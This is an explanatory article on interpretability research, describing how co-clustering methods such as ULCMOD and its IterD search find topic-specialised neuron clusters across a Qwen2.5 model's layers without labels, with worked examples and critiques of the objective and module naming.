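# Finding topic-specialised neuron clusters across a language model's layers without labels

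## What is a topic-specialised neuron cluster, and why look for one without labels?

A topic-specialised neuron cluster is a group of neurons, the small computing units inside a language model, that is more active on one kind of text than on others. One cluster may be most active on programming exercises, another on non-English text. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained neural networks, look for such clusters because a large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, many of which are hard to interpret alone. The older way to find a cluster is to choose a category, such as "coding" or "translation", and pick out the neurons that are most active on texts with that label. Label-free methods instead infer the groups from a record of the neurons' activity, without a list of categories.

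### The feed-forward neuron

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues note in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) that the feed-forward networks hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters. The hidden units of these networks are the neurons that the clustering methods group.

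Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Configurable Foundation Models*, write out the gated form of the layer, which the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use. For a token vector $x$, the activation of neuron $i$ is

$$a_i(x) = \sigma(g_i \cdot x + c_i)\,(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where $g_i$ and $w_i$ are two sets of input weights, $c_i$ and $b_i$ are constants, and $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function. The first factor works as a gate: when it is close to zero, the activation is close to zero too, unless the second factor is very large. (An ungated layer has one set of input weights and computes $\sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$.) The output of the whole layer is a sum over its $d_{ff}$ neurons,

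$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_{ff}} a_i(x)\,v_i + b^{O}$$

where $v_i$, the neuron's output weights, is a vector as long as $x$, and $b^{O}$ is a constant vector.

Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the layer's output. Deleting a set of neurons therefore removes a known quantity from that output, but the effect on later layers has to be worked out separately. The order of neurons within a layer doesn't matter, so the architecture gives no reason to group neuron 12 with neuron 13 rather than with neuron 9,000. Researchers have to group neurons by their weights or behaviour, and decide which similarities count.

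Most studies use activation to measure how much a neuron contributes, because a neuron with a tiny activation can add little to the layer's output. The measure is imperfect, since a neuron with a long output weight vector can add more than one with a higher activation and a short output weight vector. Xiao and colleagues compared activation with the size of the vector each neuron adds in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. For each token and each layer, they switched off the neurons with the lowest values. They could switch off about 70 per cent of the neurons by activation, or about 80 per cent by vector size, with almost no loss of performance. Since a minority of neurons is enough at any one token, it is reasonable to ask whether particular groups of neurons contribute most on particular kinds of text.

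Even GPT2-medium, a small model by current standards, has 98,304 feed-forward neurons. Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model from Alibaba, has 28 layers with 18,944 feed-forward neurons each, or 530,432 in all.

### Why one neuron is a poor unit

Some neurons respond mainly to one subject. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) shows a neuron that is active in medical text, such as biomedical abstracts, and not in other text. It also reports neurons that are each most active on places in one region, such as Canada, Japan or Latin America, and others that are active on any non-English text. If all neurons were like this, we could find a medical cluster by collecting the medical neurons.

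Not all neurons are as clear as the medical neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found their clear examples by comparing activations over 100 million tokens in GPT-2 models trained from five different random starting points, and keeping the neurons that had a close counterpart in the other models. Between 1 and 5 per cent passed, depending on the model (in one GPT2-medium, 1,253 of the 98,304). These "universal" neurons usually had a clear interpretation, and their activation was low most of the time and occasionally very high, as one would expect from a detector of a single thing. The other neurons' activations usually followed a bell curve with no such peaks. Some neurons that failed the filter may still be clear, since a neuron could detect one thing in one model and have no counterpart in another. But the low pass rate and the bell-shaped profiles together suggest that the medical neuron is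 an exception.

Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is a pattern across several neurons and each neuron is part of several patterns. This can work because most concepts are absent from most texts, so the patterns seldom interfere with each other.

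Under superposition, a group of neurons can indicate a topic more clearly than any of its members. Suppose one neuron is active on medicine and poetry, a second on medicine and tax law, and a third on medicine and football scores. None of them is specific to medicine, but their average activation is high on medicine and lower on the other topics. Duplication is another reason to look for groups. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicate neurons for the same word, so even a neuron with a clear meaning may be one of several that respond to the same thing. Superposition also limits grouping, because a method that assigns each neuron to exactly one cluster ignores the neuron's other roles. Some methods therefore let clusters share neurons.

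### The search with labels

In *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) surveyed the methods of the time. They use "neuron" more broadly, to mean a single output dimension of any network component. In a large family of these methods, the researcher starts with a concept, collects texts that have it and texts that lack it, and ranks the neurons by how well their activity separates the two. Sajjad et al. criticise the corpus-based methods in this family for scoring each neuron alone and so missing neurons that carry a concept jointly.

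Zhang and colleagues applied the approach to Google's T5 and Switch Transformer models. They divided three functions into 576 yes-or-no classification problems: 529 on telling two senses of a word apart, 39 on whether a factual statement is correct, and 8 from standard language-understanding benchmarks. For each problem, they listed the 1 per cent of neurons in each layer whose activity best predicted the answer. Lists for problems within the same function shared more neurons than lists for problems from different functions, and networks with random weights did not show this pattern. Some neurons served more than one function, with a clear overlap between factual knowledge and benchmark tasks.

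They then tested whether the specialised neurons are grouped together. They divided the neurons in each T5 layer into 16 "experts", using an existing technique that relies on correlations among the neurons rather than on topic labels. Only afterwards did they check the experts against the 576 problems. About 21 per cent of the experts held significantly more knowledge neurons than expected by chance, against 6 per cent when they divided the same layers at random. For benchmark tasks the figures were 12 per cent and under 1 per cent. For word senses they were 34 and 25 per cent, so most of the apparent concentration also appears under a random division. Disturbing the top-ranked experts, about 3 per cent of the total, reduced accuracy on classification tasks to the level of guessing.

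This work was already partly label-free, since it formed the groups without labels and used labels only to interpret them. Its main limitation was that it grouped neurons only within a layer. If a topic had neurons in both layer 3 and layer 20, they would fall into separate groups that someone would have to match by hand. *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Huang and Fu, 2023) used groups of this kind to fine-tune ordinary models as mixtures of experts, in which each input passes through only some of the groups.

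Xiao and colleagues moved the search to chat models in 2024. They defined seven categories (coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing), took 1,000 instructions for each from the public dataset Infinity-Instruct, and averaged each neuron's absolute activation over the tokens of each instruction. They then scored each neuron for each category by average precision. To compute this, they ranked all the instructions from highest to lowest activation, found the share of instructions up to and including each one in the category that belonged to it, and averaged those shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.14, because one in seven instructions belongs to the category.

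The best neurons for coding, mathematics and translation scored above 0.8 in most layers. Scores dropped quickly after the best few, and the average neuron did no better than chance. When Xiao and colleagues set the top 5 per cent of neurons for a category to zero, the model's predictions generally worsened most on that category. The exceptions were the knowledge neurons in Llama and the translation neurons in Mistral, whose removal made predictions much worse in every category. Xiao and colleagues suspect that these lists included neurons that are active on almost any input.

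Researchers disagree about how much the seven lists overlap. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the label-free method ULCMOD, describes the overlap as considerable and gives it as a reason for a new approach. Xiao and colleagues themselves call the neurons for different categories "distinctly different", and the only pair they single out as more similar than chance is translation and linguistics. Two random lists of 5 per cent would already have a similarity of 0.05, and by that standard "considerable" seems too strong for most pairs.

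A weaker complaint is valid, because ranking neurons separately for each category lets the lists overlap without limit, so they do not divide the model into distinct groups. Seven lists of 5 per cent also cover at most 35 per cent of the neurons, which leaves at least 65 per cent undescribed.

### The circularity

The deeper objection is that people choose the categories, and the neurons listed for a category depend on which texts the researcher put in it. Yu and colleagues argue that nobody knows in advance which functions form separate groups in a model, so researchers cannot hand-pick the texts that would reveal them.

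The "knowledge" category of Xiao and colleagues shows what can go wrong when a search relies on labels. It combines 17 of the dataset's own labels, including legal, astronomical, clinical and religious knowledge. It also includes "geometry knowledge", although mathematics is a separate category. If a model handled law and astronomy with entirely different neurons, the search would still return one list of knowledge neurons, only with lower scores. Knowledge was among the four categories with less specialised neurons. This could be because the model has few specialised neurons for factual knowledge, or because the category doesn't match any division inside the model. The search results don't distinguish between these explanations.

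Filtering the data makes the problem worse. Xiao and colleagues kept only instructions that belonged to exactly one of the seven categories. This is sensible for clean comparisons, but it removes mixed cases, such as a coding problem that needs mathematics, which could have shown whether the model treats the two as separate at all. Zhang and colleagues concede in their limitations that their functions overlap, that the categories may not suit transformers, and that the field may need categories derived from the models themselves.

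That last suggestion nearly describes how label-free methods work. They take the activity of all neurons on a varied collection of texts and look for neurons whose activity rises and falls together, or for groups of neurons that are active on particular groups of texts. A group for law may emerge without anyone having chosen law as a topic in advance.

The drawback of working without labels is that the clusters come without names. A researcher who selects neurons for coding knows what they were selected for, but someone has to name a cluster from an activity table by reading the texts on which it is most active, and this brings human categories back in. The researcher also still influences which clusters can be found by choosing the texts. A collection without medical text cannot yield a medical cluster, however the model is organised, and ULCMOD itself ran on texts drawn in equal numbers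 from the same seven categories.

### What a "topic" may turn out to be

A label-free method finds texts that affect the neurons in similar ways, but what those texts share may not be what a reader would call a topic. For example, a request in French to translate a two-line medical abstract into English is about medicine, asks for a translation, is mostly in French, and is formatted as a short instruction. A cluster that is active on this request may be responding to any of these features.

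Single neurons already vary in this way. Besides the medical and the non-English neurons, Gurnee and colleagues describe some whose activity depends on a token's position in the text, and others associated with plurals or negation. The clusters found by Yu and colleagues are just as mixed. In one run with five groups, they asked a language model to describe the texts, and it listed prompts that assign the model a role or a detailed task, short direct queries, text in languages other than English, creative writing, and competitive programming problems, of which only the last is close to being a subject.

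This ambiguity also affects labelled searches. Xiao and colleagues attribute the high scores for coding, mathematics and translation to sequences in those instructions that look unlike ordinary English. If so, a "translation neuron" may be responding to Chinese or French words rather than to the task of translating. Testing this would require texts that vary task and language separately, such as French questions that ask for no translation and translation requests written wholly in English.

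## How can neuron clusters and topics be inferred together?

A search without labels starts without knowing which texts share a topic or which neurons belong together, and these two problems depend on each other. If we knew which texts shared a topic, we could find the topic's neurons by checking which ones are unusually active on those texts. We could also start from a known cluster of neurons and find its topic by reading the texts on which they are most active.

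One way to infer neuron clusters and topics together is to put the data in a table, with a row for each neuron and a column for each text, and group the rows and columns at the same time. Statisticians call this co-clustering. ULCMOD, Yu and colleagues' method, applies it to all the layers of a language model at once, but the idea comes from older work on words and documents.

### Co-clustering words and documents

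Dhillon (2001), in *Co-clustering documents and words using Bipartite Spectral Graph Partitioning*, started from a table with one row per word and one column per document. Each cell holds a weight, such as how often the word occurs in the document. He observed that a grouping of the documents implies a grouping of the words, because each word can join the document group in which its total weight is highest. Word groups imply document groups in the same way.

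One could therefore guess the document groups, derive the word groups from them, derive new document groups from those, and repeat. Dhillon considered this procedure too naive because it typically produces groups of very unequal size.

To see where the imbalance comes from, he treated the table as a graph. Every word and every document is a node, and a line connects each word to each document that contains it, weighted by the corresponding cell. The "cut" of a partition is the total weight of the lines between different groups. A low cut is good because it means that words mostly occur in documents of their own group. But putting every node in the same group gives a cut of zero, the lowest possible.

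Dhillon therefore divided the cut by the size of each group. For two groups $V_1$ and $V_2$, the quantity to minimise is

$$Q(V_1,V_2) = \frac{\mathrm{cut}(V_1,V_2)}{\mathrm{weight}(V_1)} + \frac{\mathrm{cut}(V_1,V_2)}{\mathrm{weight}(V_2)}$$

He used the version known as the normalised cut, in which a node's weight is the total weight of its lines and a group's weight is the sum of its nodes' weights. A very small group has a small denominator, which makes $Q$ large.

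Finding the best partition is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works for every large table. Dhillon solved an easier problem instead. He let each node have any real number as its score, rather than one of two labels, and this relaxed version has an exact solution. If $W$ is the table, $D_1$ a diagonal matrix of its row totals and $D_2$ a diagonal matrix of its column totals, the first step is to compute the scaled table

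$$W_n = D_1^{-1/2}\,W\,D_2^{-1/2}$$

The solution comes from the second pair of singular vectors of $W_n$. Singular vectors are pairs of patterns, one over the rows and one over the columns, that together rebuild a table. The first pair here reflects only the row and column totals. In the second pair, the row pattern gives each word a score and the column pattern gives each document a score. Dhillon rescaled the scores, put them in a single list and split it with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each item to the nearest of $k$ centres and then recomputes the centres. This sorts the words and documents together into two groups. For more groups, he used more singular vectors.

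ULCMOD has the same overall form, with neurons in place of words, but its cell contents, objective and search method differ.

### Building the activation matrix

The model first processes a collection of samples. Let $a_{i,j,t}$ be the activation of neuron $i$ at token $t$ of sample $j$, and let $T_j$ be the number of tokens in that sample. Like Xiao and colleagues, Yu and colleagues take absolute values and average them over the tokens:

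$$\bar{a}_{i,j} = \frac{|a_{i,j,1}| + |a_{i,j,2}| + \cdots + |a_{i,j,T_j}|}{T_j}$$

They then convert each neuron's averages to z-scores. If $\mu_i$ is the mean of neuron $i$'s averages over all samples and $\sigma_i$ is their standard deviation, the cell in the activation matrix is

$$A_{i,j} = \frac{\bar{a}_{i,j} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

A value of 2 means the neuron is two standard deviations more active on this sample than on average. The paper's appendix has $\sigma_i$ in the numerator where $\mu_i$ should be. This is apparently a misprint, since the sentence before the formula introduces both the mean and the standard deviation, and the paper calls the result a z-score.

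The difference would matter because the printed formula would count a neuron that is steadily active on everything as highly active on every topic. If a neuron's averages on four texts are 1.01, 1.01, 0.99 and 0.99, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.01. The correct formula then gives the row (1, 1, −1, −1), but the printed formula gives (100, 100, 98, 98).

Each of the three steps discards information. Taking the absolute value makes a neuron that is strongly negative on code and strongly positive on poetry look equally active on both. Averaging can make a neuron with one very high activation in a long text look the same as one with a low activation on every token. The z-score removes each neuron's general level of activity, so averages of (6, 6, 2, 2) and of (0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) both become (1, 1, −1, −1).

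The z-score keeps a few neurons with large activations from dominating every sum, but it also magnifies small differences. After z-scoring, the steady neuron in the example above has the same row as the other two, although its activity varies by only 1 per cent around its mean.

Yu and colleagues drew 1,200 samples from each of the seven Infinity-Instruct categories. They used 7,000 to find the modules and kept 1,400 for testing. The matrix for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 530,432 neurons, has about 3.7 billion cells.

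### What counts as a good partition

The researcher chooses the number of modules, $K$. Each module is a pair $(U_k, S_k)$, where $U_k$ is a group of neurons and $S_k$ is a group of samples. Every neuron and every sample must belong to exactly one module, and each module must contain at least one neuron and one sample. A neuron with no clear specialisation must therefore still be assigned to a module.

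Yu and colleagues present the one-module rule as a simplification. They interpret a neuron's module as its primary function, and suggest that examining the activations afterwards could reveal its other functions.

Their first criterion for a good partition is that neurons should be highly active on the samples in their own module. They measure this with "activation modularity", the mean of all cells that lie inside a module:

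$$\xi(F) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i\in U_k}\sum_{j\in S_k} A_{i,j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}|U_k||S_k|}$$

$F$ is the set of modules, and $|U_k||S_k|$ is the number of cells in module $k$, which we call its area. If we sort the rows and columns by module, the modules form rectangular blocks along the diagonal of the table, and $\xi$ is the average value in those blocks.

The formula doesn't include the cells outside the blocks, but it accounts for them indirectly because each row of z-scores sums to zero. The whole table therefore sums to zero too, so the total outside the blocks is the negative of the total inside. If the mean inside is positive, the mean outside must be negative.

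Maximising $\xi$ alone can produce a useless partition. Yu and colleagues warn that it may produce one very large module and many very small ones. An invented example shows another problem. Suppose we have 1,000 neurons and 100 texts, and on one odd text, 999 of the neurons have an average z-score of 3 and the last neuron has a z-score of 0. We put the 999 neurons in a module with the odd text, and the last neuron in a module with the other 99 texts. The blocks then have only 999 + 99 = 1,098 cells, 999 of which belong to the odd text, and $\xi$ is about 2.7. This is far higher than the 0.4 to 1.1 that Yu and colleagues report for ULCMOD, but the partition shows only that one text is odd.

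The second criterion is the "balance score", the harmonic mean of the areas:

$$B(F) = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}$$

Small values dominate a harmonic mean. For two modules with areas of 9,999 and 1, the ordinary mean is 5,000, but the harmonic mean is just under 2. In general, $B$ can't exceed $K$ times the smallest area, so a single tiny module makes $B$ small.

ULCMOD maximises the product of the two criteria,

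$$\mathcal{L}(F) = \xi(F)\cdot B(F)$$

In the invented case, the two areas are 999 and 99, so $B$ is about 180 and $\mathcal{L}$ is about 490. Two equal modules, each with 500 neurons and 50 texts, have $B$ = 25,000. Even if $\xi$ were only 0.4, $\mathcal{L}$ would be 10,000, so the balanced partition scores much higher.

Because the two criteria are multiplied, halving $B$ is acceptable only if $\xi$ more than doubles. Yu and colleagues don't derive this trade-off from any property of language models, and a different one (using the square root of $B$, for instance) would give different modules. With $N$ neurons and $M$ samples, $B$ reaches its maximum of $NM/K^2$ when all modules have the same number of neurons and the same number of samples. The partitions that Yu and colleagues report for the 7B model come within 5 per cent of that maximum.

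The same formula shows why $\mathcal{L}$ does not help in choosing $K$. The maximum of $B$ shrinks with the square of $K$, so $\mathcal{L}$ tends to fall as the number of modules rises, whether or not the extra modules are meaningful. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, $\mathcal{L}$ falls from 64.6 million with five modules to 9.0 million with twenty, although $\xi$ more than doubles.

### The IterD algorithm

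Trying every partition is impossible because, with ten modules, the number of ways to assign the 7B model's neurons has more than 500,000 digits. Yu and colleagues instead use a step-by-step search called Iterative Decoupling (IterD).

1. **Start.** IterD begins with some division of the neurons and samples into $K$ modules. This can be random, or it can come from a basic clustering method such as k-means.
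2. **Neuron pass.** IterD keeps the sample groups fixed and goes through the neurons one at a time. For each neuron, it computes $\mathcal{L}$ for all $K$ possible placements, including the current one, and puts the neuron where $\mathcal{L}$ is highest. The move takes effect before IterD considers the next neuron.
3. **Sample pass.** IterD keeps the new neuron groups fixed and does the same for the samples.
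4. **Stop.** IterD repeats the two passes until a full round changes nothing.

The same search finds both the topics and the neuron clusters. It compares neurons using the sample groups and samples using the neuron groups. The topics are named only after the search.

Computing $\mathcal{L}$ from scratch for every placement would be very slow. For the 7B model with ten modules, a single neuron pass compares about 5.3 million placements, and the blocks contain roughly 370 million cells. Yu and colleagues don't spell out a shortcut, but one follows from the definitions. Before the neuron pass, we add up each neuron's activations on each sample group:

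$$R_{i,k} = \sum_{j\in S_k} A_{i,j}$$

These sums stay valid for the whole pass, because the sample groups don't change. Write $n_k$ for the number of neurons in module $k$ and $m_k$ for its number of samples. We need only three running totals:

$$T = \sum_k\sum_{i\in U_k} R_{i,k}, \qquad D = \sum_k n_k m_k, \qquad H = \sum_k \frac{1}{n_k m_k}$$

$T$ is the sum of all cells inside the blocks, and $D$ is the number of those cells. So $\xi = T/D$ and $B = K/H$, and therefore

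$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{K\,T}{D\,H}$$

If neuron $i$ moves from module $p$ to module $q$, the totals become

$$T' = T - R_{i,p} + R_{i,q}$$

$$D' = D - m_p + m_q$$

$$H' = H - \frac{1}{n_p m_p} - \frac{1}{n_q m_q} + \frac{1}{(n_p-1)\,m_p} + \frac{1}{(n_q+1)\,m_q}$$

Each placement now takes a few operations, no matter how many cells the table has. The sample pass works the same way, using each sample's summed activation on each neuron group.

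In these formulas, the change in $T$ depends on how active the neuron is on each group of samples, while the changes in $D$ and $H$ depend only on how many neurons and samples the modules have. A neuron that is much more active on one group will therefore usually go to that group, but one whose summed activity is nearly equal across groups may go wherever it most improves the balance.

### A worked example

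Take two modules, four neurons and four samples. The activation matrix is:

| | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | $s_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| $u_2$ | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| $u_3$ | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| $u_4$ | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two samples might be programming exercises and the last two poems. Suppose the search starts with the samples split correctly but $u_3$ in the wrong module. Module 1 contains neurons $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ and samples $s_1$ and $s_2$. Module 2 contains only neuron $u_4$ and samples $s_3$ and $s_4$.

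Module 1 has six cells, four equal to 1 and two equal to −1, and module 2 has two cells, both equal to 1. The eight cells sum to 4, so $\xi$ = 0.5. The areas are 6 and 2, so $B = 2/(1/6 + 1/2) = 3$, and $\mathcal{L}$ = 1.5.

The neuron pass now takes each neuron in turn:

| Neuron | Sum on $s_1, s_2$ | Sum on $s_3, s_4$ | $\mathcal{L}$ if it stays | $\mathcal{L}$ if it moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
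| $u_1$ | 2 | −2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| $u_2$ | 2 | −2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| $u_3$ | −2 | 2 | 1.5 | 4 |
| $u_4$ | −2 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 |

The first two neurons stay in their current modules. Moving $u_3$ to module 2 raises $T$ from 4 to 8 and leaves $D$ at 8, so $\xi$ = 1. Both areas are now 4, so $B$ = 4 and $\mathcal{L}$ = 4. The move takes effect immediately, so $u_3$ is already in module 2 when IterD compares the two placements for $u_4$. IterD leaves $u_4$ in its current module.

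In the sample pass, moving any sample to the other module would lower $\mathcal{L}$ from 4 to 1.5, so the samples stay too. A second round changes nothing, so the search stops. Correcting one neuron improved both criteria here. In a real model the two criteria often conflict, because the neurons that are most active on a topic need not make up an equal share of the whole.

### What the search guarantees

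With immediate moves, $\mathcal{L}$ never falls, because each neuron takes the best available placement and its current one is always among the options. If a neuron stays where it is in a tie, every move raises $\mathcal{L}$, so the search never returns to an earlier partition. Since there are finitely many partitions, the search must eventually stop.

This argument would fail if the algorithm reassigned all neurons at once. It might then move many neurons into the same small module to improve the balance, and make that module far too large. Some related algorithms don't have this problem, such as CoclustMod, a method for words and documents described in *CoClust* (Role, Morbieu and Nadif, 2019). Like ULCMOD, CoclustMod alternates between rows and columns and uses each row's sums over the column groups. But the best group for a row depends on the column groups and not on where the other rows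 are, so the order of the rows doesn't matter. In ULCMOD, each neuron's best module depends on the earlier assignments, because $\mathcal{L}$ includes the module sizes.

A different order of neurons can therefore lead to different modules. A different starting point can too, because IterD finds only a local optimum, which is a partition that no single move can improve. Moving several neurons and samples together might still improve it.

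The four-neuron table gives an extreme case. Suppose module 1 starts with neurons $u_1$ and $u_3$ and samples $s_1$ and $s_3$, and module 2 with the rest. Each neuron then has one 1 and one −1 in each sample group, so its sums are zero, and the samples' sums over the neuron groups are zero too. Every move leaves $\mathcal{L}$ at 0. If ties leave assignments unchanged, IterD stops at once, although a partition with $\mathcal{L}$ = 4 exists. Exact ties won't occur in a table with billions of different values, but IterD can still stop at a partition that isn't the best.

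A common precaution is to run the search from several starting points and keep the best result. The software that Role and colleagues describe has an option for this, and one of their examples uses 30 runs. Yu and colleagues report one value of $\mathcal{L}$ for each model and number of modules, with no spread over repeated runs, so we can't tell how much the modules would change with a different starting point.

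### When the average activation is negative

The product $\xi \cdot B$ rewards balanced modules only when $\xi$ is positive. If $\xi$ is negative, a larger $B$ makes $\mathcal{L}$ more negative, which rewards lopsided modules. For example, a partition with $\xi$ = −0.1 and $B$ = 100 has $\mathcal{L}$ = −10, while a partition with $\xi$ = −0.2 and $B$ = 20 is worse on both criteria but has a higher $\mathcal{L}$ of −4.

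A negative $\xi$ also removes the protection against empty modules. As a module shrinks to nothing, $B$ and $\mathcal{L}$ both go to zero. The search avoids this without a separate rule when $\mathcal{L}$ is positive, because zero is then the worst possible result. But if $\mathcal{L}$ is negative, zero is an improvement, so an explicit check is needed to stop the search from emptying a module.

Such a start could easily happen by accident. If we cluster the neurons and the samples separately, we still have to pair the neuron groups with the sample groups, and Yu and colleagues don't describe how they do this. In the four-neuron table, pairing the right groups wrongly gives $\xi$ = −1 and $\mathcal{L}$ = −4. IterD recovers from that start in two rounds because every neuron fits another cluster much better, but recovery isn't guaranteed for a large table. A random start is also risky, since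 it gives a $\xi$ close to zero that may be positive or negative.

We can easily avoid this problem by comparing the possible pairings before the search and choosing the one with the highest total activation inside the modules. No move can lower $\mathcal{L}$, so once it is positive, it stays positive. The k-means partitions that Yu and colleagues use for comparison all have a $\xi$ of at least 0.4, so starting the search from sensibly paired clusters would probably be safe.

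### What ULCMOD changes in co-clustering

The activation matrix has to change first, because Dhillon's method needs non-negative weights and its scaling step divides by the square root of each row's total. In ULCMOD's matrix, about half the information is in the negative values, and every row total is exactly zero, so the scaling step would divide by zero. Yu and colleagues use spectral co-clustering as one of their comparison methods but don't explain how they adapted it.

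The objective also measures balance differently. The normalised cut measures a group's size by the total weight of its lines, so a few very common words can count for as much as many rare ones. ULCMOD counts neurons and samples instead, so a module with 50,000 neurons has the same area whether those neurons respond strongly to its samples or hardly at all.

Dhillon preferred the spectral approach partly because older heuristics, which improve a given partition through local changes, tend to get stuck. ULCMOD returns to local changes, which let it work on the actual objective rather than a relaxed version, and uses the balance score to prevent the unequal groups Dhillon warned about. *Co-clustering Document-term Matrices by Direct Maximization of Graph Modularity* had already taken this direct approach for text in 2015 with Coclus, an algorithm that alternates between rows and columns (implemented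 as CoclustMod in the package that Role and colleagues describe). Yu and colleagues contribute the new objective and its application to the neurons of a whole language model, not the alternating search itself.

Coclus also corrects for differences between column totals, which ULCMOD does not. It compares each cell with the value expected from its row and column totals. A long document has a high column total, which raises the expected values in that column, so the document's length alone doesn't count in favour of any group. ULCMOD's z-score corrects only the rows. If a text makes most neurons more active than usual, it has high values in most rows of the activation matrix, and many neurons will tend to be assigned to whichever module contains it. Only the balance score counteracts this.

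ULCMOD, Dhillon's 2001 method and Coclus are also restricted to pairing each group of rows with exactly one group of columns. Role and colleagues call such methods diagonal. *Information-Theoretic Co-clustering* (Dhillon, Mallela and Modha, 2003) drops this requirement and lets the number of row groups differ from the number of column groups. It measures a co-clustering by how much information about the link between rows and columns is lost, and its algorithm also alternates between rows and columns until it reaches a local optimum.

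One of their examples is a table with six rows and six columns. The first two rows have weight only in the first three columns, the next two only in the last three, and the final two in nearly all the columns. The natural result is three groups of rows and two groups of columns, with the third row group linked equally to both column groups.

If the rows were neurons, the third group would contain neurons about as active on code as on poetry. A diagonal method with two modules has to put each of these neurons in one or the other. In ULCMOD, the z-score first enlarges any small differences in such a neuron's activity between texts. Those differences then help decide its module, along with the need to keep the modules the same size.

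## Which clusters were found, and how much of the picture comes from the method?

Yu and colleagues ran ULCMOD on three chat models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and divided each into 5, 10, 15 and 20 modules. Most of the modules they describe come from the 3B model. Many match recognisable kinds of text, such as programming problems, stories or non-English text. But the modules are nearly equal in size because of the objective, and equal sizes alone would split a large topic as the number of modules grows.

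### The texts behind the modules

The search for modules used 7,000 texts from Infinity-Instruct. Li, Du and colleagues (*Infinity Instruct*, 2025) built this dataset from a pool of more than 100 million instructions in existing public collections. They used a language model, Qwen1.5-72B, to label the instructions with the abilities they require, then merged similar labels by clustering and by hand. This left more than 15,000 detailed labels under 26 broad ones. They acknowledge that labelling with existing models may introduce bias.

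Xiao and colleagues sorted 66 of the detailed labels into their seven categories, and Yu and colleagues followed the same procedure, including the filter that removes texts belonging to more than one category. The search used about 1,000 texts per category. Filtering out the overlapping texts may partly explain any clean separation between the modules.

The filter excludes only requests that fall into more than one of the seven categories. A coding request that also involves role-play can stay, because none of the 66 labels covers role-play. This allowed ULCMOD to find some groups that cut across the categories.

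### Five modules and their names

To name a module, Yu and colleagues first computed how active its neurons are on each text $j$, on average:

$$x_{j,k} = \frac{1}{|U_k|}\sum_{i\in U_k} A_{i,j}$$

They took the texts with the highest values for each module, put the texts for all modules into one prompt, and asked a language model what each module's texts had in common. The modules' short names are based on these summaries. They don't say which language model they used or how many texts they took per module.

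When Yu and colleagues used five modules for the 3B model, they named them Role-Playing, Information Retrieval, Non-English, Writing, and Math & Code. The five appendix summaries mentioned earlier follow the same order, so they probably come from the same run.

| Name of the module | What the language model reported about its most active texts |
|---|---|
| Role-Playing | Prompts that specify a persona or a task in detail |
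| Information Retrieval | Short, direct queries, often a single line |
| Non-English | Mostly text in other languages, with various tasks |
| Writing | Creative writing, particularly stories and screenplays |
| Math & Code | Algorithmic and competitive programming problems |

The summaries don't fully support some of the names. Information retrieval is a task, but its summary mainly describes the length and directness of the texts, and also mentions simple commands. "Math & Code" suggests that mathematics exercises are among the texts that activate the cluster most, but its summary mentions mathematics only as something a programming problem may require. The names matter because Yu and colleagues later use them to argue that simple functions use early layers and complex functions use late ones.

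The procedure also names each module from its top-ranked texts. With five modules of equal size, each would contain 1,400 texts. If the prompt included 20 texts per module (an invented figure), the name would be based on a number of texts equal to 1.4 per cent of the group. Because the formula ranks all texts, some of the top ones may belong to another module's sample group.

A language model can find something in common among almost any set of texts, especially if it is prompted to look for it. Yu and colleagues don't report whether groups of randomly chosen texts get equally confident summaries, or whether a second language model can use the names to match unseen texts to modules. Without these controls, it is hard to assess their claim that all the modules correspond to interpretable functions. One module in their ten-module partition is called "Non-English 2", presumably because two modules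 had much the same summary, and we can't tell from the name how the two differ.

The choice of texts may also have shaped the summaries. Three of the ten labels in Xiao and colleagues' writing category are "Scriptwriting", "Script Writing" and "Screenwriting Ability", and the summary of the Writing module specifically mentions screenplays. If the collection had been full of business letters, the same neurons might have been described differently.

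Still, ULCMOD's modules only partly match the seven categories that went in. The role-play and short-query modules match none of them, and the knowledge and ethics categories have no module of their own at $K = 5$. A search with Xiao and colleagues' labels could not have produced this result.

### Why the modules are nearly equal in size

The balance score is highest, at $NM/K^2$, when all the modules are the same size. This is because the harmonic mean of positive numbers can't exceed their geometric mean, which in turn can't exceed their ordinary mean. If module $k$ has $n_k$ neurons and $m_k$ samples, then

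$$B \le \left(\prod_k n_k m_k\right)^{1/K} = \left(\prod_k n_k\right)^{1/K}\left(\prod_k m_k\right)^{1/K} \le \frac{N}{K}\cdot\frac{M}{K} = \frac{NM}{K^2}$$

For the 7B model, $N$ is 530,432 and $M$ is 7,000, so the limit with five modules is about 148.5 million. Yu and colleagues report 145.2 million, or 98 per cent of the limit. If the sample groups were exactly equal, the neuron group sizes would have a standard deviation of about 16,000 around their mean of 106,000.

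The other clustering methods that Yu and colleagues ran on the same model gave less even groups:

| Modules | Largest possible $B$ (millions) | ULCMOD | Spectral co-clustering | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148.5 | 98% | 82% | 50% |
| 10 | 37.1 | 97% | 87% | 55% |
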